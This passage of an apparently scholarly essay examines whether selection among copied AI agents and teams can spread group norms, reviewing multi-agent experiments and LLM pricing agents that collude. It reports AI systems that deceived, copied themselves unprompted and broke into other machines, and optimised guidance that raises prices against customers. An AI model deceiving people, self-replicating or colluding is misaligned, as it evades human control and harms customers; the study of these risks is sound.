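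Boudry argues that current models only appear to deceive, because they continue the kind of story they find themselves in. Darwinian deception would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and developers tend to retrain any model they catch deceiving. He published a condensed version of his essay as a commentary in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that the origin of deception makes little difference. Whether it evolved or came from training, deception gives a system influence over people, which could help the system gain the ability to copy itself and vary, and so lead to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry maintains in *What Does AI Want?* that a deployed model has no interests to serve, since deceiving people has no effect on its future copies. But deception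 would affect an agent's future copies if a business copied its most profitable agents and deceiving clients raised profits.

The most important argument for group norms in Müller and colleagues' reply is that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks does indeed have about a 90% chance of finding no failures.

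Boudry accepts that the tests will look only at outward behaviour, but notes that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They still had accidents, and *The Selfish Machine?* itself mentions domesticated potatoes that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. The commercial hens are a closer parallel to AI testing, since their breeder measured outward behaviour accurately but in the wrong setting. Not knowing what goes on inside an organism matters less if the breeder tests it under the conditions in which it will live.

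The last disagreement is about timing. *Evolvable AI* cites the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that development is gradually moving towards an ecosystem. This system keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Boudry points out that which agents reproduce depends largely on two benchmarks that people chose. Müller and colleagues respond with reports that AI systems have copied themselves without being told to and have broken into other machines to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem possible and that the stakes are too high for regulators to wait for certainty. Boudry distrusts that principle because it has done harm elsewhere, for example when fear of radiation led countries to burn more coal and gas instead of using nuclear power.

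They still agree on a good deal. Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider catastrophe less likely while breeder-like control lasts. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the three propose putting the reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralised human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't act on the two scenarios without a measurable way to tell when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need such control. They would assess both the model and the whole system around it.

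### Selecting norms without seeing them

Both sides are mostly thinking of a single system that protects itself in ways that harm people. Control over reproduction is a good defence against such a system, since people can refuse to copy an agent that resists them. It is a much weaker defence against harmful norms in teams. A team in the advertising firm can acquire a harmful custom without any agent deceiving its owner, copying itself or resisting being shut down. Even if the agents are fully docile and the firm controls every copy, the firm's own choices spread the custom.

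Selection can change a behaviour through its effects, even if nobody scores the behaviour itself. Muir recorded deaths and eggs rather than pecking, and his selection favoured hens that fought less because their cages had fewer deaths and more eggs. Ellen and colleagues review a similar result in pigs. Irene Camerlink and her co-workers bred two lines for one generation according to the inherited effect each pig had on its companions' growth. The offspring of both lines grew equally well, but those bred for the more helpful effect bit less and did less damage to other pigs' tails, a difference that weighing them would not have revealed.

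Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for cases where people change a breed by keeping the animals they like best, without planning to change it. Boudry and Friederich discuss the idea as a step between deliberate breeding and natural selection. A firm that keeps its highest-earning teams of AI agents would be doing the same, because it would also be keeping whatever habits go with high earnings. Its monthly figures wouldn't show whether a team earned more by passing on difficult clients or by holding prices.

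Selection can spread a norm even if the norm has only a small effect on earnings. Suppose a firm has thousands of teams, half of which follow a norm that raises earnings by 2%, while luck makes each team's monthly earnings vary by about 10% either way. Every month the firm closes the lowest-earning tenth and replaces them with copies of randomly chosen survivors. In the first month it closes 8.3% of the teams that follow the norm and 11.7% of the others, so the share of teams following the norm rises by one percentage point, too little for anyone to notice. If the copies inherit the norm and nothing else changes, that share reaches about 61% after a year and more than 90% after five.

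An operator could use the same process to select against harmful norms, by also scoring teams on complaints from clients and errors that other teams had to correct. Muir got peaceable hens because he counted deaths as well as eggs, and because the victims' lost output lowered the score of the family that had pecked them. By contrast, harm to people outside a team doesn't lower the team's earnings unless somebody arranges for it to.

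### Does anyone select whole teams?

Boudry quotes an objection from the researcher Eric Drexler that bears on premise 4. According to Drexler, developers select parameters, architectures and training procedures, not whole systems that have to struggle for survival. What looks like one AI system may be dozens of models that start up on demand, do a short task and vanish, and a group that doesn't last can't leave descendants.

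The agents may vanish, but the operator normally keeps the prompts, tools, shared documents and reporting rules that produced them. The operator can reuse and copy this arrangement, so it can multiply even when none of the original agents is still running. Drexler's point does hold for norms that exist only in a conversation.

Lattimer and colleagues scored groups when they tested different ways of organising agents, and anyone who adopts the winning design has selected a group. That is a single choice among designs that people wrote, whereas selection that builds up a norm requires many rounds, with new variants descending from earlier winners. The Darwin Gödel Machine works this way, as did the market in which Pilgrim and colleagues let agents go bankrupt, but both select individual agents rather than groups.

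Human organisations have found reasons to judge groups instead. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* starts from the hens and argues that farmers, sports teams and professional organisations have all moved away from assessing individuals when individual success came at the expense of the group. An operator whose best agents leave their errors for others would have the same incentive. It would also find selecting teams easier than farmers did, because it can save a copy of every team, wait for the results and then restart the best. When Ellen and colleagues tried to breed hens for survival within a commercial company's normal operations, the company had to mate the birds before most had lived long enough to give useful results, so selection was weak. In one generation, the selected line survived 12 days less than the unselected one.

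Without an operator, selection between groups is less likely. Rainey's mats needed reeds far enough apart to stop them merging, and agents loose on the internet might have nothing comparable. They could mix freely and borrow from one another, which lowers F, the between-group share of variation. The ecosystem scenario is therefore dangerous mainly because, as Hendrycks argued, it favours agents that copy themselves well. Norms that serve a group are more likely to come from breeders, who keep groups apart, unless separate servers or accounts happen to do the same.

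Breeders can also select on a mix of individual and group performance. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, estimated from their data that giving group performance 20% of the weight would achieve nearly as much as selecting whole groups. An operator who ranked agents mainly on their own work, but gave some weight to their teams' results, might already be selecting among teams to a significant degree. The 20% figure is specific to body weight in quail.

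Whether the quail lived with relatives mattered even more. The researchers bred for heavier birds kept in cages of 16, with relatives in some cages and randomly chosen birds in others. Weight rose ten times as fast when cage mates were related, and fewer birds died, because a bird that inherited a tendency to attack others was likely to live with birds that shared it and suffer from their attacks. The same effect explains why cooperation spread at the firm described earlier, which ranked agents individually but paired each one with a copy of itself.

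## Experiments that select among AI agents

Muir could attribute his hens' peacefulness to selection because he could compare them with unselected hens in the same cages. Experiments on AI agents seldom include such a comparison. They also differ in whether researchers copy individual agents or whole groups. If selection between groups can outweigh selection within them (premise 3), costly cooperation should decline when researchers copy the best individual agents and spread when they copy the best groups.

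### Copying the best individuals

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents decided how much to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect its partner to repay it. But donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round, and how the recipient's partner in that round had behaved before that. Agents end with 10 units each if nobody gives, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything.

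After each game, Vallinder and Hughes kept the six richest agents and replaced the other six. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models from 2024. Average wealth rose into the thousands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell from an already low level with GPT-4o.

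Generosity can spread if other donors give more to agents that have been generous, even though every gift makes the donor poorer and the richest agents survive. In the most successful Claude run, generous agents outlasted stingier ones in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Selection within a single group can therefore favour cooperation when the group already rewards it, much as selection within a team maintains a convention.

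But selection may not have caused the trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Giving might therefore have risen among Claude agents and fallen among GPT-4o agents even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility, and their design cannot rule it out. The agents also knew the rules of the game and that the best half would survive, so they could have worked out a good strategy by reasoning.

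The differences between runs of the same model are more relevant to group selection. Claude populations became cooperative in three runs out of five. In those three, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of early generosity to become cooperative. Five runs are too few to establish this, because the three cooperative runs would have the three highest starting points by chance one time in ten. Still, populations of the same model developed very different customs, and selection between groups requires such variation. An operator could have spread the best population's customs by copying it, but in this experiment nothing passed from one run to another.

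Pilgrim and colleagues supplied the missing control in their market for arithmetic answers. When the market charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In the control, tokens were free and each wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Judged by these figures alone, selection seems to have had about twice as much effect in the control, changing accuracy by 57 percentage points rather than 27.

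The comparison reverses when the markets are measured against the neutral condition, in which agents were replaced at random and reached 67% accuracy. The token market ended 57 points below that level, while the market with fines ended only 27 points above it. The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant over ten runs, so it is uncertain how far rewording alone improves accuracy. The evidence for selection is that final accuracy in each market differed significantly from the neutral result.

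Pilgrim and colleagues also traced each agent's ancestry. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, all the final agents descended from one founder. The largest family averaged 93% of the final population, compared with 32% under random replacement. Any other habit in the founder's prompt would have spread along with its brevity. A custom that is common at the end of one run may therefore have had no effect on success. Only its recurrence across runs would suggest that selection favoured it.

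The arithmetic market experiment is the clearest demonstration that selection can change what agents do even when their weights stay the same and they have no information about what the market rewards. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast it with an experiment by Ying and colleagues, in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and became deceptive. Those agents changed through reflection, and none were replaced. However, the agents in the arithmetic market never interacted, so that experiment could not produce a norm.

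### Imitation across random groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, the agents interact and can imitate agents from other groups. The simulation has 512 users, each with an assistant that follows a short program. One of three language models wrote each program when prompted for a strategy with either a selfish or a collective attitude. In each generation, every user plays four games of 20 rounds in randomly formed groups. Each user then looks at one randomly chosen other user, and is more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if that user earned more.

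The table shows results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

| Game | Collective prompts, groups of 4 | Collective prompts, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

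The researchers think group selection probably explains the high shares of collective prompts in the public goods and shared resource games with groups of four. In the public goods game, this explanation does not fit agents that simply always contribute. The game doubles each 1-unit contribution and splits it equally among the group, so a contributor in a group of four gets back only 0.5 units. When groups are random, agents that always contribute should be replaced by agents that never do.

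However, many of the programs contribute only when others do, so defecting can lower an agent's earnings. Suppose an agent contributes in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else contributed in the round before. Gemini's collective programs come closest to this rule. Four such agents earn 2 each in every round, or 40 each over the game. If one of them switches to never contributing, it earns 2.5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 19, for a total of 21.5, which is 18.5 less. In a group that already contains a defector, an agent that follows the rule earns only 0.5 less than if it never contributed, because it stops contributing after one round.

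If a share q of all users follow the rule and the rest never contribute, the chance that an agent's three partners all follow it is q³. Following the rule is advantageous when q³ × 18.5 is larger than (1 − q³) × 0.5, which means q must exceed about 30%. In groups of 64, all 63 partners must follow the rule, so q must be above 95%. Conditional cooperation can therefore explain the advantage of small groups, even though nobody sorts the agents.

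Whether this counts as group selection depends on the definition. In a mixed group, the defector still earns more than each conditional cooperator, 21.5 against 20.5, so selection within groups favours defection. Conditional cooperators do better overall only because some groups consist entirely of them, which the Price equation would count as selection between groups. But the groups break up after every game and leave no daughter groups, so the simulation cannot show whether selection favours norms that groups themselves pass on.

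The researchers also varied the number of games that users play before they imitate anyone. When users play few games, some collective users happen to meet only cooperative partners and become unusually successful. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* describes this luck as the signal that multilevel selection acts on. Playing more games should reduce the effect of luck, but when the researchers raised the number from four to 16, the shares of collective prompts in groups of four were almost unchanged, at 40%, 19% and 54%. Luck in meeting partners therefore did not sustain the collective prompts. The test does not rule out an advantage between groups, though, and inferring from average payoffs that there was none would be Wilson's averaging fallacy.

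The 40% share of collective prompts is less impressive than it looks. Attitudes occasionally change at random, so the share would average 50% if payoffs had no influence. Imitation also depends only weakly on payoffs. A user copies an equally successful peer 50% of the time, and a peer that is ahead by a tenth of the possible payoff range 52.5% of the time. Under these rules, a steady payoff disadvantage for collective prompts of about 0.5% of the range would be enough to hold their share near 40%.

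Collective and selfish prompts earned almost the same in the public goods game with groups of four. As imitation became more sensitive to payoffs, the share of collective prompts generally fell at both group sizes. Small groups seem to have removed most of the penalty for cooperating without giving collective prompts a clear advantage. The collapse of cooperation in large groups is better established, since selfish prompts dominated and welfare was low in all three games.

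Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied how the outcome of imitation depends on whom agents can imitate. In their game, six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a disaster may wipe out what they kept. The researchers measured the earnings of five models in mixed groups, then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more.

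In a population of six agents that all play together, the calculation favours Qwen3-235B, the model that contributes least relative to its partners. When the risk of disaster is 90%, groups reach the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when the model is chosen at random. In a population of 30 agents that play in random groups of six, selection at moderate and high risk instead favours Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributes exactly its fair share of 20.

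The reason is clearest when one Qwen agent plays with five agents that each contribute 20 units. Qwen usually contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the pool reaches only 118 of the 120 units needed. With a 90% risk of losing everything, Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 units and each of the others 2.0, so agents that compare payoffs only within the group would imitate Qwen. But each agent in a group that reaches 120 keeps 20 units, so withholding the last 2 units lowers Qwen's own expected payoff by nearly 18.

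An operator who ranks agents only against their own teammates would repeat the mistake seen in the population of six. Comparing agents across teams corrects that mistake here without selecting whole groups, because the last payment brings the payer more than it costs. Huynh and colleagues caution that the winner changes when selection is weak or when they remove one of the five models. At low risk, Qwen wins in both populations.

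### Copying what a whole group shares

Before language models became common, researchers tested selection for group success on reinforcement learners, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used a population of 50 agents, with five playing at a time. In one game, apples grow only if a player leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns that player nothing. In another, apples stop growing back if the players pick them too quickly.

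Each learner had a small second network that gave it extra reward based on how well it and the other players were doing. This reward network worked like a set of social motives, and the researchers let it evolve. In one setup, each player had its own reward network, and the researchers selected networks by that player's score. Randomly matched groups then did no better in the cleaning game than learners without a reward network, which collected almost nothing, and only moderately better in the harvesting game. In another setup, all five players in a group had the same reward network, and the researchers selected networks by the group's total score. Cooperation then emerged in both games, even though matching was still random.

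Sharing a reward network is enough to explain the difference. If all five players have the same network, their average score is a fifth of the group's total, so ranking networks by either number gives the same order. In effect, sharing raises F, the between-group share of variation, to 1 for the players' motives. Wang and colleagues got similar results by giving players separate networks and matching cooperative players with one another, which also raises F. Matching players this way without a reward network brought no improvement.

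Wang and colleagues compare a shared reward network to a cultural norm that can spread independently of the individuals who hold it. They add that their experiment is not a standard case of multilevel selection, because the players keep changing which network they use. The evolved network trained the learners to cooperate by rewarding them for it, although no person had chosen what it should reward. So the experiment supports premise 3, but it did not produce a norm that counts as "not trained for" in the sense used here.

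In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) applied selection to a set of written rules, called a constitution. Six language-model agents in two teams gather wood, stone and gems on a small grid for 40 turns, and can attack or steal from one another. Every ten turns, the program removes the agent that has delivered the least. All the agents share the same constitution, which the researchers score by how the whole society does. The score, which can reach at most 0.6, goes up with progress on the teams' building projects and the survival of agents, and goes down with conflict.

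The search began with rules that told agents to sabotage their opponents. For 30 rounds, a language model revised promising constitutions, and the researchers kept the ones that scored well. They ran three separate populations of constitutions and let the best move between them every five rounds. The table compares the winner with three constitutions that did not evolve.

| Constitution | Score | Project progress | Actions spent on messages or gifts |
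|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude 4.5 Opus in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved constitution has seven rules in order of priority. An agent carrying something its team needs must deliver it before doing anything else. It must deliver more than the teammate who has delivered least, gather when it has nothing to deliver, and seek whatever the team lacks most. It should give surplus to teammates and announce a resource location only if it holds at least two units. Finally, it must not attack or steal unless another agent has attacked it that turn.

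Most of the improvement came from higher productivity. The first rule resembles the speed of Williams's deer, because an agent that delivers promptly gets more done whatever its teammates do. The rules about sharing and retaliation are closer to norms because they concern relations between agents. Kumar and colleagues argue that agents stopped sending messages because the common rules made everyone predictable. This is plausible, but testing it would require a society in which only some agents follow the rules.

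All agents in a society have the same constitution, so selection within a society can't work against selection between societies, just as in a clonal group. An operator would create similar conditions by giving every member of a team the same instructions and keeping the instructions of the best teams.

It is harder to judge how much selection contributed, because the model that rewrote the constitutions had good information about what to aim for. It was given each constitution's score, productivity and conflict rate, and was asked whether agents were wasting turns. The evolved rule against fighting includes the explanation "Minimizing conflict protects score." Pinker's worry about directed mutation applies here, since the model might have found these rules through intelligent revision, without much help from selection.

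The comparison with Claude 4.5 Opus does not isolate the effect of selection. Claude had one attempt and no feedback, and its prompt described the game without giving the scoring formula. Three searches with a single population of constitutions reached best scores of 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536, so revision and selection together did not always succeed. To separate their effects, researchers could give the rewriting model the same feedback but choose at random which constitutions it revises.

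*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026), a follow-up, applied the same method to a six-player public goods game and produced a rule that depends on enforcement. Each player receives 10 tokens per round, and the game multiplies the common pool by 1.5 before sharing it equally. A player can also spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. The evolved constitution tells everyone to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they will do so, and spend 1 token punishing a player who contributed less.

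If all six players obey and contribute their 10 tokens, each gets 15. A player who keeps its tokens while the other five contribute gets 22.5, but loses 15 if the others then punish it. That leaves it with 7.5, so contributing is the better choice. Societies with this constitution scored 0.472, compared with 0.376 for societies whose members proposed rules and voted on them. In 30 runs across three games, the voting agents never proposed punishment.

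Selection may have contributed little to the discovery. The instructions for the search explained free-riding and stated that full contribution was best for the group. A second prompt told a model to judge whether the rules resisted free-riding and used punishment strategically. The voting agents also read a worked example of free-riding and advice to use punishment strategically, but nobody told them that full contribution was best for the group or asked them to judge rules by how well they resisted free-riding. Gupta and colleagues describe votes on rules as a form of cultural selection too, but in both experiments voters choose between proposals and nobody copies a successful group.

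Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game but kept the evolved constitution. When the pool shrinks to three quarters of its size instead of growing, the best policy is to contribute nothing and keep 10 tokens. Players who obey the constitution get only 7.5. A player who refuses while the others obey gets 16.25 before fines but only 1.25 after them, so obedience is still the better choice. In this version, the evolved constitution scored 0.477, while voting societies scored 0.536 and societies without rules scored 0.513. As Boyd and Richerson's model predicts, punishment can maintain a norm that no longer benefits anyone. If an operator changed a team's incentives without resuming selection, the old norm might persist.

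*Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel and co-workers, June 2026) tested premise 3 more directly. According to Huynh and colleagues, it found that prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection. The Price equation predicts this contrast, which is better evidence than a search that selects only groups. However, a single agent can carry a prompt to another group, so the result does not show that selection can spread norms that exist only in what members expect of each other.

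### A decisive experiment

The table shows which comparisons the other experiments include. A random control replaces whatever the researchers are selecting without regard to success.

| Experiment | What spreads | Random control | Individual and group selection compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Agents' strategies | No | No |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | Yes | No |
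| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* | Choice of model and attitude | No | No |
| Huynh and colleagues | Choice of model | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward networks | No | Yes |
| Kumar and colleagues | Shared rules | No | No |

To test whether selection can favour norms that belong to groups, researchers would need many groups that develop their own customs. They could start with 40 groups of six agents, all running the same fixed version of one model, and give each group notes shared only among its members. The groups would play a social dilemma until their behaviour settled. Before selecting any groups, the researchers would copy several and check, as described earlier, that each copy resembled its parent more than it resembled other groups.

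The main experiment would then run under four conditions:

| What the researchers copy | Successful ones | Random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups, with prompts, memories and notes | Selection between groups | Chance and copying errors |
| Single agents, placed in other groups | Selection among individuals | Effects of moving agents |

Moving agents between groups can destroy a norm by itself, so without the random condition for single agents, researchers might blame individual selection for damage that migration had done. They should replace the same number of agents per round in all four conditions, and they should not show the groups' earnings to any model that rewrites prompts or notes. The agents may know the payoffs of the game, but they should not know that the researchers will copy some groups and close others. If they knew, they might cooperate in response to the competition even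 without selection, as the players in the French experiment did.

Suppose a norm of restraint leaves the agents that follow it worse off than their groupmates. If premise 3 is right, the norm will become more common when researchers copy successful groups than when they copy groups at random, and less common when they copy successful individuals. If it spreads just as much under random copying as when they copy successful groups, the cause lies in the model or the copying process. If it also spreads when they copy successful individuals, it probably benefits the agents that follow it, either directly or because their groupmates enforce it.

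The researchers should also track a convention that has no effect on earnings, such as whether a group says M or Q. In a single run, one letter might become universal because the most successful group happened to use it. Any incidental habit of the winning founder could spread the same way in Pilgrim and colleagues' market. But over many runs, selection should favour M about as often as Q, after allowing for any bias the model already has.

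A single run would prove little, even for restraint. Suppose 20 of 40 groups begin with the norm, and in each of 20 rounds researchers replace eight randomly chosen groups with copies of randomly chosen survivors. Chance alone would typically move the share of groups with the norm by about 23 percentage points. Averaging ten runs would reduce this to about 7 points. If the researchers instead replaced the eight poorest groups each round, the norm's share would rise above 90% in the same 20 rounds, provided that the norm raised a group's earnings by half a standard deviation and copies inherited it reliably.

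Such an experiment would not be very expensive. Kumar and colleagues paid $50 to $100 for each search of about 180 six-agent simulations. Ten runs of all four conditions would take 32,000 simulations, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 at the same price.

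## Collusion as a selected group norm

In most of the experiments so far, a group's success harmed nobody outside it. Agents that clean a river or spare a stock of fish do better, and the simulation contains no one else they could harm. Two agents selling similar products also face a social dilemma, because each can take customers from the other by cutting its price, but both earn less if both do so. If they cooperate by holding their prices, however, they benefit at the expense of their customers, who pay more.

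Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of outsiders or against the rules that people gave them. The Price equation doesn't distinguish it from other kinds of cooperation. In the B/C condition, extra earnings raise B whether they come from less waste or from higher prices, and customers' losses aren't counted. An operator who selects groups by their earnings therefore favours restraint that reduces waste and restraint that raises prices equally.

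### A market with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two sellers each make a product at a cost of 1 per unit. Customers buy one product or nothing, and more of them choose a product when its price falls. If each seller charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both charge 1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92 for each. The table shows the profits per round for each combination of these prices. The figures for unequal prices and for buyers are calculated from the paper's demand formula.

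| Prices | Profit of each seller | Joint profit | Buyers' loss compared with competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.92 | 33.7 | 67.5 | 38.8 |
| One 1.92, one 1.47 | 11.8 at the higher price, 36.8 at the lower | 48.6 | 12.5 |
| Both 1.47 | 22.3 | 44.6 | 0 |

By colluding, the sellers gain 22.9 between them and their customers lose 38.8.

Suppose an operator runs both sellers in many such markets. If it replaces the less profitable seller in each market with a copy of the more profitable one, high prices disappear from every market where one seller undercuts the other, because the undercutter earns 36.8 and its rival 11.8. If it instead compares whole markets by joint profit and replaces the least profitable with copies of the most profitable, colluding pairs rank first and high prices spread. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same order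 of individual payoffs from a different demand formula: undercutting pays most, followed by colluding, competing and being undercut.

Sellers that meet repeatedly can also retaliate. A seller might start at 1.92 but charge 1.47 for good once its rival has undercut it. Over ten rounds, an undercutter facing this retaliator earns 36.8 once and 22.3 nine times, or 237.5 in total, while two retaliators who meet keep colluding and earn 337 each. The undercutter still earns more than its rival, which gets 212.5, so it ranks higher if sellers are compared only within their own market. But if the operator ranks sellers from all markets on one list and pairs them at random, retaliators do better on average than undercutters once they make up about a tenth of the population. Like the conditional cooperators in small groups, they succeed because some of them meet one another. Once retaliators reach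 that share, collusion can therefore spread even if nobody ranks whole markets.

### Collusion without selection

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation, occasionally tried a random price, and updated the estimate for the price it had just used. The programs had no prior information about the market and could not communicate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but remained substantial with three or four.

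The retaliation matters because a program might also charge too much by mistake. Calvano and his co-authors thought high prices caused by mistakes would not greatly concern regulators, because they expected firms to get rid of programs that failed badly at maximising profit. That argument relies on selection, which their experiment did not include, since each program changed through its own experience and no program replaced another. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which made it doubtful that firms would use such programs.

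Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the market described above for 300 rounds. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next decision. The researchers told the agents to maximize long-run profit and didn't hint at collusion, but prices rose above the competitive level.

How far prices rose depended on harmless-looking wording in the prompts. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal. The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Pairs of agents given the first prompt charged considerably more and came close to monopoly profits. When asked, these agents also answered that a lower price sells more, so including that information in the second prompt did not cause the difference.

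The agents' notes may be part of the explanation, since agents with the profit prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and her co-authors reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. The tendency to keep prices high is therefore partly stored in text that a successor agent could inherit.

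In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79, still above the competitive level.

### What each comparison would favour

Fish and colleagues also gave one seller the profit prompt and its rival the undercutting prompt. The seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. But when both sellers had the same prompt, their joint earnings were higher with the profit prompt. The experiment didn't select among prompts, but an operator who did so based on these earnings would keep the undercutting prompt when comparing sellers within a mixed market, and the profit prompt when comparing markets where both sellers share a prompt. The operator would see nothing in the profit prompt that recommends collusion.

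*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found a similar reversal between models. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, each running on a cheap model from one of four developers. Lee measured collusion on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit. When all four sellers ran on the same model, collusion averaged 79% with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. GPT markets scored −15%, because prices often drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

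In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and tended to keep prices high, while its rivals charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. Sellers choosing a model by these earnings would switch to DeepSeek, but if they all did, they would end up in the uniform market that scored only 24%. Someone choosing one model for the whole market by joint profit would pick Claude instead.

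### An optimiser that rewrites the sellers' guidance

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) reports the nearest thing to an evolved collusive norm. Two sellers running on GPT-5.2 share a page of guidance that starts blank. Each sees its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's prices. They trade for 30 rounds in each of four simulated markets. A language model acting as the optimiser then reads the eight records, one per seller per market, and revises the guidance after each one. Its task is to raise the sellers' combined profit through general advice. It may not mention specific prices or use the guidance to pass secret messages. The sellers then trade with the new guidance, and the cycle repeats until the optimiser has completed three rounds of revision.

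The sellers already charged more than the competitive price when the guidance was blank, and they still did at the end. Their total profit did not change significantly, but prices became steadier, and each seller's profit moved closer to what it would earn if both charged monopoly prices.

The second change can happen without the first because Tian measured each seller's distance from the monopoly profit separately. In the two-seller market above, the monopoly profit is 33.7 each. Sellers earning 38 and 22 are 8.0 away from it on average, while sellers earning 30 each are only 3.7 away, although both pairs earn 60 in total. The improvement from the blank guidance to the final version had a p-value of 0.03. With only four markets and several rounds to compare, that is modest evidence that the sellers coordinated better. The experiment provides no evidence that optimisation made collusion more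 profitable overall.

Tian then tested the final guidance in four markets that had different demand and were not used during optimisation. The sellers again kept prices stable and coordinated about as well as before. The ban on specific prices probably helped because it limited the optimiser to writing general rules.

The first revision told sellers to consider their price relative to their rival's and to abandon any price at which sales collapsed. The second added that a seller should "ratchet" its price upward when its rival's price drifted up, keeping the same discount. The third recommended pricing clearly below the leading seller, avoiding identical prices, and giving up on price increases after a couple of weak results.

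Tian interprets these rules as tacit coordination, which is convincing for the second revision. If each seller follows the other's increases, prices can climb without either proposing it. The advice to be the cheaper seller is harder to explain this way, because the two sellers can't both be the cheaper one, and one that tries will undercut its rival. The rules Tian lists also don't include punishing a price cut, which Calvano and colleagues treat as essential to collusion. The stable prices may therefore result more from both sellers' caution than from a norm they enforce.

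### Selection or design?

Tian's loop is directed design, not selection. Each revision replaced the previous one whether or not it earned more, so versions never competed. The optimiser also had access to its objective and the sellers' reasoning. This is the case that worried Pinker, in which the source of new variants, rather than selection, explains the whole result. The loop would have combined design and selection if Tian had kept, say, ten versions of the guidance, tried each in its own markets and revised only the most profitable, much as Kumar and colleagues did with their constitutions.

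The design nevertheless targeted the group, because the optimiser was set to raise the sellers' combined profit and both sellers read the same text. A rule that helped one seller at the other's expense counted as an improvement only if the total also rose. The evolved guidance is also "not trained for" in the sense used here, since no person wrote the advice to ratchet prices upward and the loop did not change the model's weights. An operator could reach a collusive norm this way within three revisions, long before selection among copied teams had much effect.

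### Enforced rules and written bans

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared two ways of preventing collusion. In their market, two firms decide how much of two goods to produce, and each can make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Competing firms produce some of both goods, while colluding firms divide the market by each concentrating on one. The researchers graded each run by how much more specialised and concentrated production was than it would be under competition. They tested three models in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

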